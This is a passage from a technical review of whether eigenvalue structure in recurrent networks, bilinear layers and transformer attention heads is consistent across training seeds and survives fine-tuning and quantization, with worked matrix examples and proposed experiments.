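In one task, the networks had to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by the input. A complex pair of eigenvalues with a phase of 7.2 degrees would turn the state by 7.2 degrees per step, producing a wave that repeats every 50 steps. The networks had one fixed point for each input frequency, where a single, slightly unstable complex pair had roughly the right phase. This held across architectures and activation functions, with small systematic deviations. The paper plots the average frequency with its standard error, which for 30 networks is less than a fifth of the standard deviation, so a narrow band on the plot doesn't show that individual seeds agree closely.

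In another task, the networks had to add up one of two noisy inputs, chosen by a context signal, and ignore the other. Perfect addition requires a memory that never fades, which means an eigenvalue of 1. The plain networks used a single eigenvalue near 1. Its left eigenvector selected the relevant input, and its right eigenvector gave the direction that stored the running total. The gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several directions. Both architectures therefore had at least one eigenvalue near 1, but they differed in how many.

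The third task was to remember the latest value of three separate on–off signals. A typical network stored each of the eight possible combinations as a stable fixed point, where all the eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1. The fixed points and the routes between them were very similar across architectures. However, the comparison left out the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, which made the networks look more alike.

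### The same task with different eigenvalues

The title of Jarne (2020), *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, seems to contradict these results. Jarne trained plain networks, most with 50 neurons, on simple logical tasks. In the AND task, for example, the output must go high and stay high only if pulses arrive on both inputs. For each task, she trained more than 20 networks from each of two kinds of starting weights, then computed the eigenvalues of each network's recurrent weight matrix.

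Most eigenvalues stayed inside the unit circle, much as they were before training, but a few moved outside it. For AND and XOR, more than 70% of the networks had at least three eigenvalues outside, usually one real eigenvalue and a complex pair. About 10% had only real eigenvalues outside, and fewer than 10% had more than two complex pairs there. These networks all perform the same task, so studying only one would not show which features of its spectrum are typical.

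Even the same eigenvalues could play different roles. The real eigenvalue usually corresponded to the high output and the complex pair, which makes the state oscillate, to the low output, but in fewer than 20% of cases the roles were reversed. The phase of an eigenvalue therefore predicted how the state would move, but did not reliably predict which output that movement corresponded to.

The starting weights clearly affected the results on the OR task, the simplest one. Networks that started from a random orthogonal matrix mostly ended with a real eigenvalue and a complex pair outside the unit circle. Those that started from independent Gaussian weights most often ended with only one real eigenvalue outside. Jarne attributes this to the orthogonal matrix having all its eigenvalues exactly on the unit circle, so training can easily push out several at once. The task needs only one, and no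 combination of inputs activates the others.

The contradiction with the 2019 study is smaller than it looks, partly because the two papers analyse different matrices. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, so Jarne's weight matrix is the Jacobian at the zero state with no input. An eigenvalue of 1.2 there shows that the state moves away from zero, but doesn't determine where it settles. Maheswaranathan's group computed Jacobians at the states their networks used for the task. The tasks also differ. A network that produces a sine wave has to match its frequency, whereas an AND network can hold its output in many ways. The networks in one earlier study, *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019), all solved an oscillation task in the same way but solved the AND task in several ways.

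*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical hyperparameters reached qualitatively different solutions, though these fell into a handful of types.

### Harder tasks make the dynamics more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, used 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 seeds per condition, to test whether seeds agree more on harder tasks because those tasks leave fewer solutions. They made four tasks harder, mainly by adding inputs and outputs, and also lengthened the delay in a memory task. Both changes made the networks' dynamics more alike across seeds but their weights less alike. Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights when the researchers held constant how strongly training changed the networks'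 internal features.

This study fitted a matrix to each network's activity that predicts the next step from the present one, then measured the distance between two such matrices after the best rotation or reflection. It didn't compare eigenvalues directly. A distance of zero implies equal eigenvalues, but the converse is false. For example, the matrix with rows (4, −2) and (3, −1) and the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) both have eigenvalues 2 and 1, yet the distance between them is at least 3.2. The results make it plausible that eigenvalues agree more on harder tasks, but don't establish it.

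The measure of weight similarity allows for reordering the neurons but not for sign flips, the other symmetry of a tanh network, so some of the reported variation in weights may not affect the eigenvalues.

### Agreement that comes from the training method

Networks can also agree because they were all trained in the same way, even if the task allows other solutions. A mathematical example comes from Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*. They studied a linear network that receives a brief pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay τ. The network evolves continuously in time:

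dx/dt = −x + Wx + bu(t), y = cᵀx

where b carries the input u in and c reads the output y out. For all but short delays, the solution with the smallest weights is W = αccᵀ with α just below 1. It has one nonzero eigenvalue, which corresponds to a single slowly fading memory.

In the solution with the least neural activity, the N neurons instead form a chain, and the signal grows as it passes along the chain until it reaches the output at the right moment. In Qian and Pehlevan's construction, all the eigenvalues of W − I equal −N/τ. The usual interpretation of these eigenvalues gives a memory of length τ/N, which for a chain of 100 neurons is a hundredth of the delay that the network bridges. Apart from scaling and a shift, the chain's weight matrix is a Jordan block, so a small weight change can move its eigenvalues a long way.

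Qian and Pehlevan show, under some simplifying assumptions, that gradient descent from small starting weights finds a solution close to the single slow memory. If 50 seeds all produced an eigenvalue near 1, the cause could therefore be the training method's bias toward small weights as much as what the task requires.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives experimental support for this. It trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that could be predicted from the earlier networks' activity. On every task, the resulting networks solved the task without the fixed points and slow directions that ordinary training produces. Some did better than ordinary networks on difficult inputs unlike those in training. Agreement among ordinarily trained seeds is therefore good evidence of what training usually finds,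 but weak evidence that the task requires that solution.

### State-space models and the attention gate

*Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of eigenvalues in sequence models. It covers six models. S4 and LRU have a fixed matrix Λ, while in Mamba-2, a newer state-space model, Λ depends on the input. The other three use softmax, linear and norm attention, which differ in how they normalize the attention weights. The researchers trained each model on five tasks: evaluating nested lists of operations, classifying film reviews, classifying images pixel by pixel, recalling paired items and predicting text. They used one main seed and three extra ones.

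To include attention, they rewrote it as a recurrence with

Λᵢ = (ηᵢ₋₁/ηᵢ)I

For softmax attention, ηᵢ is the softmax denominator at token i, which is the sum of the exponentiated scores. All the eigenvalues of Λᵢ therefore equal a single number, which scales the whole memory at that token. This number is not an eigenvalue of the head's OV or QK matrix. It depends on the QK matrix only through the scores for a particular input, doesn't depend on the same head's OV matrix, and is never negative or complex, so we can't use it to tell whether the head copies or suppresses tokens.

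Seeds agree on this quantity partly because of how it is defined. If all of a head's scores are zero, it attends equally to all the tokens so far, so ηᵢ = i and the eigenvalue at the 100th token is 0.99 for every seed. The eigenvalues of a head whose scores are all close to zero therefore concentrate near 1 by default.

Rickenbach and colleagues found that the models that did well on the image and review tasks had many eigenvalues near 1, at least in the first layer. On the recall and text tasks, where only specific information matters, successful models also had many eigenvalues near 0. They judged that the histograms from the extra seeds support the same conclusions, but they didn't report a numerical measure of agreement between seeds, so it is hard to say how strong it is.

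A histogram can also hide important differences. Eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.999 may fall into the same bar, even though 0.999 gives a memory ten times longer. For models with several heads, the plots for the extra seeds show only one head per network, and these heads aren't matched across seeds. S4 and LRU don't have this problem, and their eigenvalues don't depend on the input, so they offer the cleanest comparison. A more informative test would check whether networks trained on the same task from different seeds have more similar eigenvalue distributions than networks of the same kind trained on different tasks.

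Similar starting values don't fully explain the patterns. S4's eigenvalue magnitudes started mostly between 0.5 and 1 and moved towards 1 during training. LRU's often moved away from their starting values near 1, and the distributions for Mamba-2 and softmax attention also changed substantially. Linear attention largely kept the shape of its initial distribution. In *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025), a state-space model's eigenvalue magnitudes started near 1 in five training runs and stayed there. Agreement between runs in such a case may show only that they started with similar eigenvalues.

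State-space models can also differ sharply between seeds. *Beyond Unit-Circle Eigenvalues* (2026) trained a model of a physical system from sixteen seeds, with a penalty for failing to conserve momentum. Only two of the trained models met the condition for conservation, in both cases because training had moved every eigenvalue to 1. Both were among the eight runs that started from a random rotation; the other eight started near the identity matrix.

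### Bilinear layers

The most specific figure for agreement across seeds comes from Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each classifier has an embedding that converts pixels to a vector, a bilinear layer and an output layer. For each digit there is a symmetric matrix Q, and the digit's logit is

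xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)²

where x is the embedded image and vᵢ is the eigenvector for λᵢ. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue raises the logit when the image resembles either its pattern or the negative of that pattern. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvalues belong to patterns that detect the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions.

Across five runs, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (angles of about 37 to 26 degrees), depending on model size, and larger models were generally more consistent. This is strong agreement for images with hundreds of pixels, but it doesn't show that the eigenvalues also agree, because eigenvalues can change while eigenvectors stay nearly the same. For example, the researchers found that weight decay shrinks many of the smaller eigenvalues towards zero but hardly affects the eigenvectors.

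Lower-ranked eigenvectors are harder to compare. If two patterns swap places in the ranking, comparing eigenvectors by rank makes them look unrelated even though both recur. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, avoided this by comparing each positive eigenvector with its best match. Among models of the same size, the similarity was around 0.9 for about the top five eigenvectors per digit.

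Choosing the best match raises the similarity, but probably not to 0.9. For random patterns over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the best of 150 candidates would typically have a similarity of about 0.1. Strokes are smooth and centred, so the real patterns vary less freely than random ones. If they effectively had 20 dimensions, the best match would have a similarity of about 0.6 by chance. This makes the similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 that the paper reports for matches with a much smaller model harder to interpret.

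Lower-ranked eigenvectors are less likely to match across seeds. Keeping only the top ten per digit lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, so training does little to constrain the rest. Their eigenvalues are also close together, so small changes can mix the eigenvectors. It would be fairer to compare the subspace that a group of them spans.

The closest thing to a later replication found a similar pattern. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) compared autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct their input, that differed only in how strongly training penalised dense activity. Their individual components agreed by only 15–50%, but the subspaces these components spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. This is not a direct test of the MNIST result, because the components are not eigenvectors and the networks didn't differ only in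 seed. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) had already argued that consistency of the whole matters more than consistency of individual components.

A comparison of the eigenvalues would first have to account for the embedding. The models in the earlier paper have no normalization layers, so stretching the embedding and compensating in W and V can change the eigenvalues of Q, as it can for a QK matrix. Multiplying the embedding into both sides of Q gives a pixel-to-pixel matrix that avoids this problem. Two networks that give the same logits for every possible image must have the same symmetric pixel-to-pixel matrix, and so the same eigenvalues. Real images don't fully determine this matrix, though, because certain pixels near the edge are almost always black. Without regularization, the top eigenvectors put large weights on such pixels.

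It is also unclear how far the results extend to large language models. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use gated layers with an activation function. Pearce and colleagues made a language model with 1.1 billion parameters bilinear by gradually removing the activation function during fine-tuning, which raised its loss by about 0.05. The paper's claim that a bilinear version must be trained from scratch may therefore be too pessimistic. However, Pearce and colleagues didn't compare such a model across seeds.

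### What could explain the agreement

Each possible explanation suggests a different experiment.

| Possible reason why seeds agree | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| The matrix is symmetric | Compute the eigenvalues of the same layers without making Q symmetric |
| The task allows few solutions | Keep the network and the images but change the labels |
| All the networks share an input basis | Rotate the input differently for each seed |
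| The starting eigenvalues were similar | Start runs from deliberately different eigenvalues |
| The training method prefers one solution | Change the optimizer, or penalise the usual solution |

Symmetry is neither necessary nor sufficient for eigenvalues to reproduce across seeds. The sine-wave networks had similar complex eigenvalues across seeds, and no real symmetric matrix has complex eigenvalues. The components of the bilinear autoencoders often differed between seeds, although each corresponds to a symmetric matrix. But if two symmetric matrices are close to each other, their eigenvalues are close too. If the eigenvalues of the MNIST models agreed only after Q was made symmetric, the earlier disagreement would come from the part of Q that never affects the output.

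A shared input basis matters much more for comparing eigenvectors than for comparing eigenvalues. Each pixel has the same meaning in every MNIST model, so researchers can compare eigenvectors directly. In a deeper network, the basis of a bilinear layer's input differs between seeds, and eigenvectors that represent the same pattern could have a cosine similarity near zero until the bases are aligned. Researchers could recreate this mismatch on MNIST by rotating the image vectors differently for each run. If the similarity returned to 0.8–0.9 after they undid the rotations, the pixel basis had only made the comparison possible. If it stayed low, the basis had also influenced what the networks learned. This could happen because optimizers such as Adam adjust each weight separately and so treat some directions differently from others.

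The evidence that the task constrains the eigenvalues is strongest in recurrent networks, where the sine-wave task fixes the phase of one complex pair and the OR task does not need all of the eigenvalues. The evidence for bilinear layers is more limited. Pearce and colleagues trained one model to decide whether an image resembled a particular digit or its negative, which a single eigenvector can compute. They consistently found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest close to zero. For ordinary digit recognition, the images themselves might account for much of the agreement, since all the networks are trained on the same centred strokes. Training several seeds on the same images with one fixed set of random labels would test this. If the top eigenvectors still had similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, their agreement would be weak evidence about how the networks recognise digits.

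## Do eigenvalues survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning leaves a network's heads and bases in place, so researchers can compare a head's eigenvalues before and after without matching heads or aligning bases. But no one seems to have published this comparison for individual OV matrices, QK matrices or Jacobians. Studies of fine-tuned language models have mostly measured singular values, which barely change, and singular vectors, for which the results conflict. The closest work to a direct measurement is a method for detecting copied models that uses both eigenvalues and singular values.

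### Singular values barely change

The broadest study covers post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared 29 pairs of models, one from before such a stage and one from after it. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and came from eight families. Some stages used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. The others used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, or related methods that train on preferences between answers.

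For each pair, the researchers divided the size of the weight change by the size of the original weights, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For each matrix, they also divided the largest change in any singular value by the matrix's largest singular value, then averaged this ratio over all the matrices.

| Training stage | Pairs | Relative size of the update | Largest change in a singular value |
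|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement or preference learning after supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 0.03–0.7% | 0.01–0.03% |
| Reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model | 6 | 0.1–8.3% | 0.01–1.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11 | 0.6–29% | 0.04–8.6% |

Two of the six runs in the middle row changed the weights by about 8%, while the other four changed them by at most 0.5%. One of the two has a counterpart that used supervised fine-tuning on the same base model, and the rotational parts of their updates have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the matched data and compute. Both runs may instead have started from a different checkpoint than the one in the comparison, in which case the measured updates include an earlier round of training.

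Other studies also found that singular values are broadly steady. Jin and colleagues found that they changed by at most 0.005 in the query, key and value matrices of one model's first layer. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) found that post-training multiplied nearly all the larger singular values of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by about the same factor. If a head's value and output weights only grew by constant factors, its OV eigenvalues would keep their signs, phases and copying score. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions changed the singular values less evenly, increasing the top ones and hardly moving the rest.

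Qi and colleagues also tested whether the changes in singular values matter to behaviour. If the original matrix is W = UΣVᵀ, with singular vectors in U and V and singular values in Σ, they write the update ΔW as

P = UᵀΔW V

To first order, the diagonal entries of P are the changes in the singular values. The off-diagonal entries connect input directions to different output directions, and for matrices that aren't square, part of the update can lie outside P. The researchers removed the diagonal part from each update and tested the resulting models on mathematics problems. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had improved the score, the model without the diagonal part scored within 4.3 percentage points of the model with the full update.

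This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the diagonal part usually made up about 1% or less of the update's squared size. Only two supervised runs had a large diagonal part, and they gave opposite results. In one, removing the diagonal part lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2. The other run trained a small model on the answers of a much larger one. There, removing the diagonal part lowered the score by 20.3 points, and removing a random part lowered it by only 5. Without the diagonal part, that model often kept reconsidering its reasoning and never gave a final answer.

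### Reports conflict on singular vectors

*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the singular vectors with the largest singular values stay nearly the same under fine-tuning in both language and vision models. Vectors in deeper layers and those with smaller singular values changed more. In BERT models fine-tuned on two language tasks, replacing the fine-tuned vectors with the pretrained ones had almost no effect on performance, while replacing them with random vectors clearly reduced it.

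Si and colleagues report the opposite pattern. In their fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, the top singular vectors were nearly orthogonal to the original ones, but the lower-ranked vectors were well preserved.

The size of the update may explain part of the conflict. Yu and colleagues divided the largest singular value of the update by that of the original matrix, and found that the leading vectors were more stable when this ratio was small. Some updates were as large as the original matrix by this measure but did not change the leading vector, because they pointed in the same direction. A large update in a new direction could replace the leading vector, as Si and colleagues observed.

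Their result could also be partly due to ranking, because they compared each new vector only with the old vector of the same rank. If fine-tuning amplifies the second direction until it outranks the first, both look completely misaligned even though neither has changed direction. Comparing each new vector with all the old ones would show whether this happened. Yu and colleagues also matched vectors by rank, so their figures may understate how well fine-tuning preserves the lower-ranked vectors.

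Jin and colleagues reported larger rotations, with angles from 25–30 degrees up to 90. These are principal angles, which compare the spaces that two sets of vectors span rather than the individual vectors. The method sorts the angles from smallest to largest, so a plot of the angles rises regardless of how fine-tuning changes the layer, and the small angles don't necessarily correspond to the leading singular vectors.

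He and Cao compared the left and right singular vectors of the same matrix and found that post-training rotated both in nearly the same way. When they undid the rotation for one of the two sets in all the attention matrices, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 85% to 0%. Applying the matching rotation to that set brought accuracy back to 84.5%. They conclude that the shared rotation encodes the core of what post-training teaches.

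A simpler explanation is that small updates produce shared rotations whenever singular values are close together. To first order, an update mixes two singular vectors by an angle that grows as the gap between their singular values σᵢ and σⱼ shrinks. The left and right angles differ only by (Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼᵢ)/(σᵢ + σⱼ), which stays small however narrow the gap is. In the earlier symmetric example with diagonal entries 1 and 1.001, a change of 0.001 turned two eigenvectors, and with them the left and right singular vectors, by 32 degrees. Undoing the turn on only one side would change the matrix by about 0.55, more than 500 times as much as the original update. A change that large could badly damage a model even if the rotation played no part in what the model learned.

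Large turns of singular vectors are therefore poor evidence that eigenvalues have moved. In the example, the eigenvalues hardly changed.

### Why steady singular values do not settle the question

Eigenvalues can also move a long way while singular values stay fixed. Take the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and multiply it by a rotation through an angle θ. A rotation does not change lengths, so the singular values remain 2 and 1. The product has trace 3 cos θ and determinant 2, which gives the eigenvalues

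λ = (3 cos θ ± √(9 cos²θ − 8)) / 2

They become complex when cos θ falls below √8/3, at an angle of about 19.5 degrees.

| Rotation | Singular values | Eigenvalues | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 2 and 1 | 1.90 and 1.05 | 1 |
| 30° | 2 and 1 | 1.30 ± 0.56i | 0.92 |
| 60° | 2 and 1 | 0.75 ± 1.20i | 0.53 |
| 90° | 2 and 1 | ±1.41i | 0 |
| 180° | 2 and 1 | −2 and −1 | −1 |

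The singular values are the same in every row, so a study that measured only them would miss the matrix's change from pure copying to pure suppression.

Fine-tuning updates may be too small in practice to rotate a whole matrix by 19.5 degrees. A rotation through θ is an update of relative size 2 sin(θ/2), so a 19.5-degree rotation requires an update of 34%. The largest update that Qi and colleagues measured was 29%, which corresponds to a rotation of about 17 degrees. If fine-tuning only rotated this matrix, its eigenvalues would have stayed real in all of their runs.

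A much smaller update can make the eigenvalues of a strongly non-normal matrix complex. The fragile matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 2) also has eigenvalues 2 and 1, but a clockwise rotation of 0.1 degrees makes them complex. That rotation is an update of 0.17%, smaller than the updates in eight of the 12 stages that followed supervised fine-tuning. Whether eigenvalues survive fine-tuning therefore depends on how non-normal trained heads are and which way fine-tuning pushes them, and we can't determine either from singular values.

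Random matrices give a rough idea of what to expect between these extremes. If the matrix and the update are both random, results on Ginibre matrices imply that an update of relative size r typically shifts an eigenvalue by at most r times the radius of the disc that the eigenvalues fill. An update of 0.2%, common in reinforcement learning, would hardly move them. An update of 29% could shift them by more than the usual distance between neighbours, which is about 0.14 of the radius for a 64-by-64 matrix. Trained heads and real updates are not random, so this is only a starting guess. Eigenvalues probably survive most reinforcement learning but may not survive heavy supervised fine-tuning.

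The shared rotation that He and Cao describe would not guarantee stable eigenvalues either. Apart from the common factor, their model of post-training replaces UΣVᵀ with (UQ)Σ(VQ)ᵀ, where Q is the shared rotation. If U and V are equal, the new matrix is a rotated copy of the old one, with the same eigenvalues. Otherwise, the eigenvalues can change. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and −1 has singular values 2 and 1, and a shared rotation of 90 degrees turns it into the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −2. The strongest effect changes from copying to suppression, and the copying score falls from 0.33 to −0.33.

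### Rotations that cancel

All these studies measured individual weight matrices, but an attention head acts through products of them. Measuring the matrices separately can overstate how much fine-tuning changes a head. For example, if fine-tuning rotates W_V's output and W_O compensates, the OV matrix stays the same even though W_V and W_O have both changed.

Suppose a head with two dimensions has W_V equal to the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and W_O equal to the identity. Its OV eigenvalues are 2 and 1. Fine-tuning multiplies W_V by a rotation of 30 degrees. If it also multiplies W_O by a rotation of −30 degrees, the rotations cancel and the eigenvalues stay 2 and 1. If it multiplies W_O by a rotation of +30 degrees instead, the OV matrix rotates by 60 degrees and its eigenvalues become 0.75 ± 1.20i. In both cases each matrix keeps its singular values and turns by 30 degrees, so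 measuring how far each matrix turns is not enough to determine whether the eigenvalues changed.

He and Cao's result does not show that this cancellation happens, because they compared the two sides of a single matrix. Cancellation requires the output side of W_V to match the input side of W_O.

Gradient descent with small steps should produce little change that cancels in the product, because such a change has no effect on the loss and the gradient therefore has no component in that direction. Weight decay can cause drift in these directions, and so can optimizers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately. Measuring how much this happens in practice requires computing the products.

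The same holds for QK matrices, within the limits imposed by rotary position encoding. Fine-tuning can also change the gains of the normalization layers, which Qi and colleagues left out of their analysis. A comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning should fold each version's gains into its own weights before multiplying the matrices.

### Spectral signatures of ancestry

Because singular values change little, they can reveal that a model a company presents as its own is a modified copy of another. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks for this using the singular values, rather than the eigenvalues, of two matrix products in each layer. One product multiplies the query weights by the key weights, and the other multiplies the value weights by the output weights. The method rescales the larger singular values to run from 0 to 1, then compares the two models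 layer by layer. A simpler variant compares only how the average singular value changes from layer to layer.

On 55 pairs of models, the two variants reached F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973. An F1 score combines missed relatives and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the maximum. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold for calling two models related on the same 55 pairs. The scores for Llama-2-7B show how the method copes with different modifications:

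| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Layer-by-layer score | Score of the simpler variant |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with its weights disguised by rescaling | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Vicuna, fine-tuned for conversation | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| Llemma, trained further on mathematics | 0.953 | 0.760 |
| Version with 70% of the weights removed, then retrained | 0.965 | 0.705 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B, cut to a fraction of the size | 0.889 | 0.940 |
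| OPT-6.7B, unrelated | 0.503 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated | 0.000 | 0.294 |

Vicuna scores as high as a disguised copy of Llama-2-7B itself, so by this measure fine-tuning left almost no trace.

A signature can identify a model's ancestry without measuring its function. Llama-2-7B, Vicuna and Llemma behave quite differently, and the signature is useful because it does not depend on those differences. Changing the sign of all the value weights in a layer would completely reverse their function but leave the singular values, and therefore the signature, unchanged.

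Wang and colleagues argue that the signature is tied to function, because they found it hard to change the singular values of a small Llama model by fine-tuning without hurting its performance. This shows that the model depends on its singular values, but not that one can tell from them what any head does.

Signatures cruder than the eigenvalues can also reveal that models are related. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, recorded how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer. The curves of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were nearly identical before and after NVIDIA fine-tuned it, and two reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5-7B also closely matched their parent. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, used the square root of the sum of squared entries of each weight matrix, which equals the square root of the sum of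 its squared singular values. Across more than 110 pairs of models, the way this number varied between layers distinguished independently trained models, models of the same series and models with a shared base. Randomly shuffling the entries within each weight matrix would destroy a model but leave both signatures unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also had to compare singular vectors to distinguish models that share a base but had different post-training. This fits the other evidence that post-training mostly changes directions. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) obtains a signature from the gate weights of feedforward blocks, so signatures are not limited to attention. Li found that a spectral signature of QK matrices forms during pretraining at the same time as the circuits that use it, so a signature can reflect both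 ancestry and function. However, recognising the signature later does not show that the circuits still work.

### The nearest direct measurement

The detection method in *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) does use eigenvalues. For each of a model's first several layers, it computes the singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K, where W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights. In the paper's notation, each row of W_Q and W_K belongs to one coordinate of the residual stream, so W_QᵀW_K is a small matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full QK matrix, W_QW_Kᵀ. The method combines the largest singular values and eigenvalues into one signature. Zhang, Xu and Zheng report that this signature still identifies derived versions of Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning, pruning and quantization.

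This suggests that the leading QK eigenvalues remain recognizable, but it is far from showing that they are stable. The signature mixes eigenvalues with singular values, and the singular values could account for much of its success. For the signature to work, a derived model also only has to resemble its parent more than an unrelated model does. The signature could still match even if an eigenvalue pair went from real to complex, which would change the pair's interpretation.

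The method also can't track individual heads, because it uses one matrix per layer. A layer's stored query and key weights normally contain all its heads, so their product is the sum of the heads' QK matrices, and the eigenvalues are those of the sum. Two heads could change in opposite ways and leave that sum unchanged. The products in *Ghost in the Transformer* have the same limitation.

Zhang and colleagues justify using eigenvalues with the first-order bound, which guarantees little for strongly non-normal matrices. They say they chose the query and key weights because fine-tuning often changes a model's knowledge or style more than where its heads attend. If that is right, the stability of QK eigenvalues would be weak evidence that OV eigenvalues are also stable.

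A direct test would need no new training, because most of the model pairs Qi and colleagues used are public. For each head, a researcher could compute the eigenvalues of the small core matrix W_VW_O before and after fine-tuning, and compare the shifts with those from random updates of the same size to W_V and W_O. Repeating the calculation with only one of the two matrices updated would show how much the changes to the two matrices cancel.

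A newer training method could help test whether the eigenvalues are related to behaviour. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalises changes to how each weight matrix acts between its original leading singular directions, usually the top 768. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on unrelated tests fell from 54.1 to 52.7 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 53.4 with the penalty. If OV eigenvalues reflect abilities that fine-tuning weakens, they should move less in the penalised model. But the penalty applies to each matrix separately and does not hold the products fixed, so the eigenvalues might move just as far in both models.

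## Do eigenvalues survive quantization?

Quantization rounds each weight to a nearby value on a coarse grid. This changes nearly every weight, and at 4 bits the changes are large. No study seems to have compared the eigenvalues of OV or QK matrices before and after quantization. The direct measurements come from networks that apply the same matrix or block many times, where small errors can build up.

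### How large the rounding error is

The simplest method divides the range of the weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *MambaQuant*, give the step for b bits as

s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Consider a 4096-by-4096 matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a range of ±0.08. Rounding a weight moves it by at most half a step. If every error within those limits is equally likely, which *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models* (2024) calls the customary assumption, the errors have a standard deviation of s/√12. A random n-by-n matrix with entries of standard deviation σ has a norm of about 2σ√n, which gives these estimates:

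| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.00063 | 0.0107 |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.00018 | 0.0031 |
| Norm of the error matrix | 0.023 | 0.39 |
| Norm of a random matrix with these weights | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Error as a share of that norm | 0.9% | 15% |

By this estimate, rounding to 8 bits changes the weights slightly more than most reinforcement learning does. Rounding to 4 bits changes them about as much as fairly heavy supervised fine-tuning.

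The estimate assumes that the errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the weights. It also compares the errors with the norm of a random matrix, but a trained matrix usually has a few much larger singular values, so the error is a smaller share of its norm.

Outlier weights can make the error much larger. If a few extreme weights stretched the range in the example from ±0.08 to ±0.8, the step would be ten times as large. The error would rise to 9% at 8 bits, and at 4 bits more than 99% of the weights would round to zero. Xu and colleagues found significant outliers in some weight matrices of Mamba, a family of state-space models.

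Quantization methods therefore often give each row, or each group of weights within a row, its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the weights that share its scale. Smaller groups also help when there are no outliers. With normally distributed weights in groups of 128, the largest weight in a group is typically about 2.8 standard deviations from zero instead of 4, and the 4-bit error falls from 15% to about 11%.

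In practice the difference can be far larger. In *Quantizing Looped Transformers*, Nux Li (2026) rounded the weights to 4 bits in the repeated part of Huginn-3.5B, a language model that runs the same layers up to 32 times. The rounded model's top prediction matched the original's at only 7.6% of positions with one scale per row, but at 86.5% with one scale per group of 128 weights.

Rounding errors are also not quite random noise, because they depend on the values being rounded. A weight that rounds to zero, for example, has an error equal to minus the weight. In *Metis* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), nearly half the values in a gradient matrix from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model rounded to zero in a 4-bit format. Nux Li found that rounding one Huginn layer to 4 bits left 10.5% of predictions unchanged, compared with 25% for random noise of the same total size. The comparison used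 only one draw of noise, but it suggests that estimates based on random noise can be too optimistic.

### Large singular values stay, small ones rise

*On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (Huang, Fang et al., 2026) measures how 4-bit rounding affects singular values. The researchers trained six language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 architectures. They used 16-bit arithmetic to simulate NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which each block of 16 values shares a scale, and compared the weights before and after rounding.

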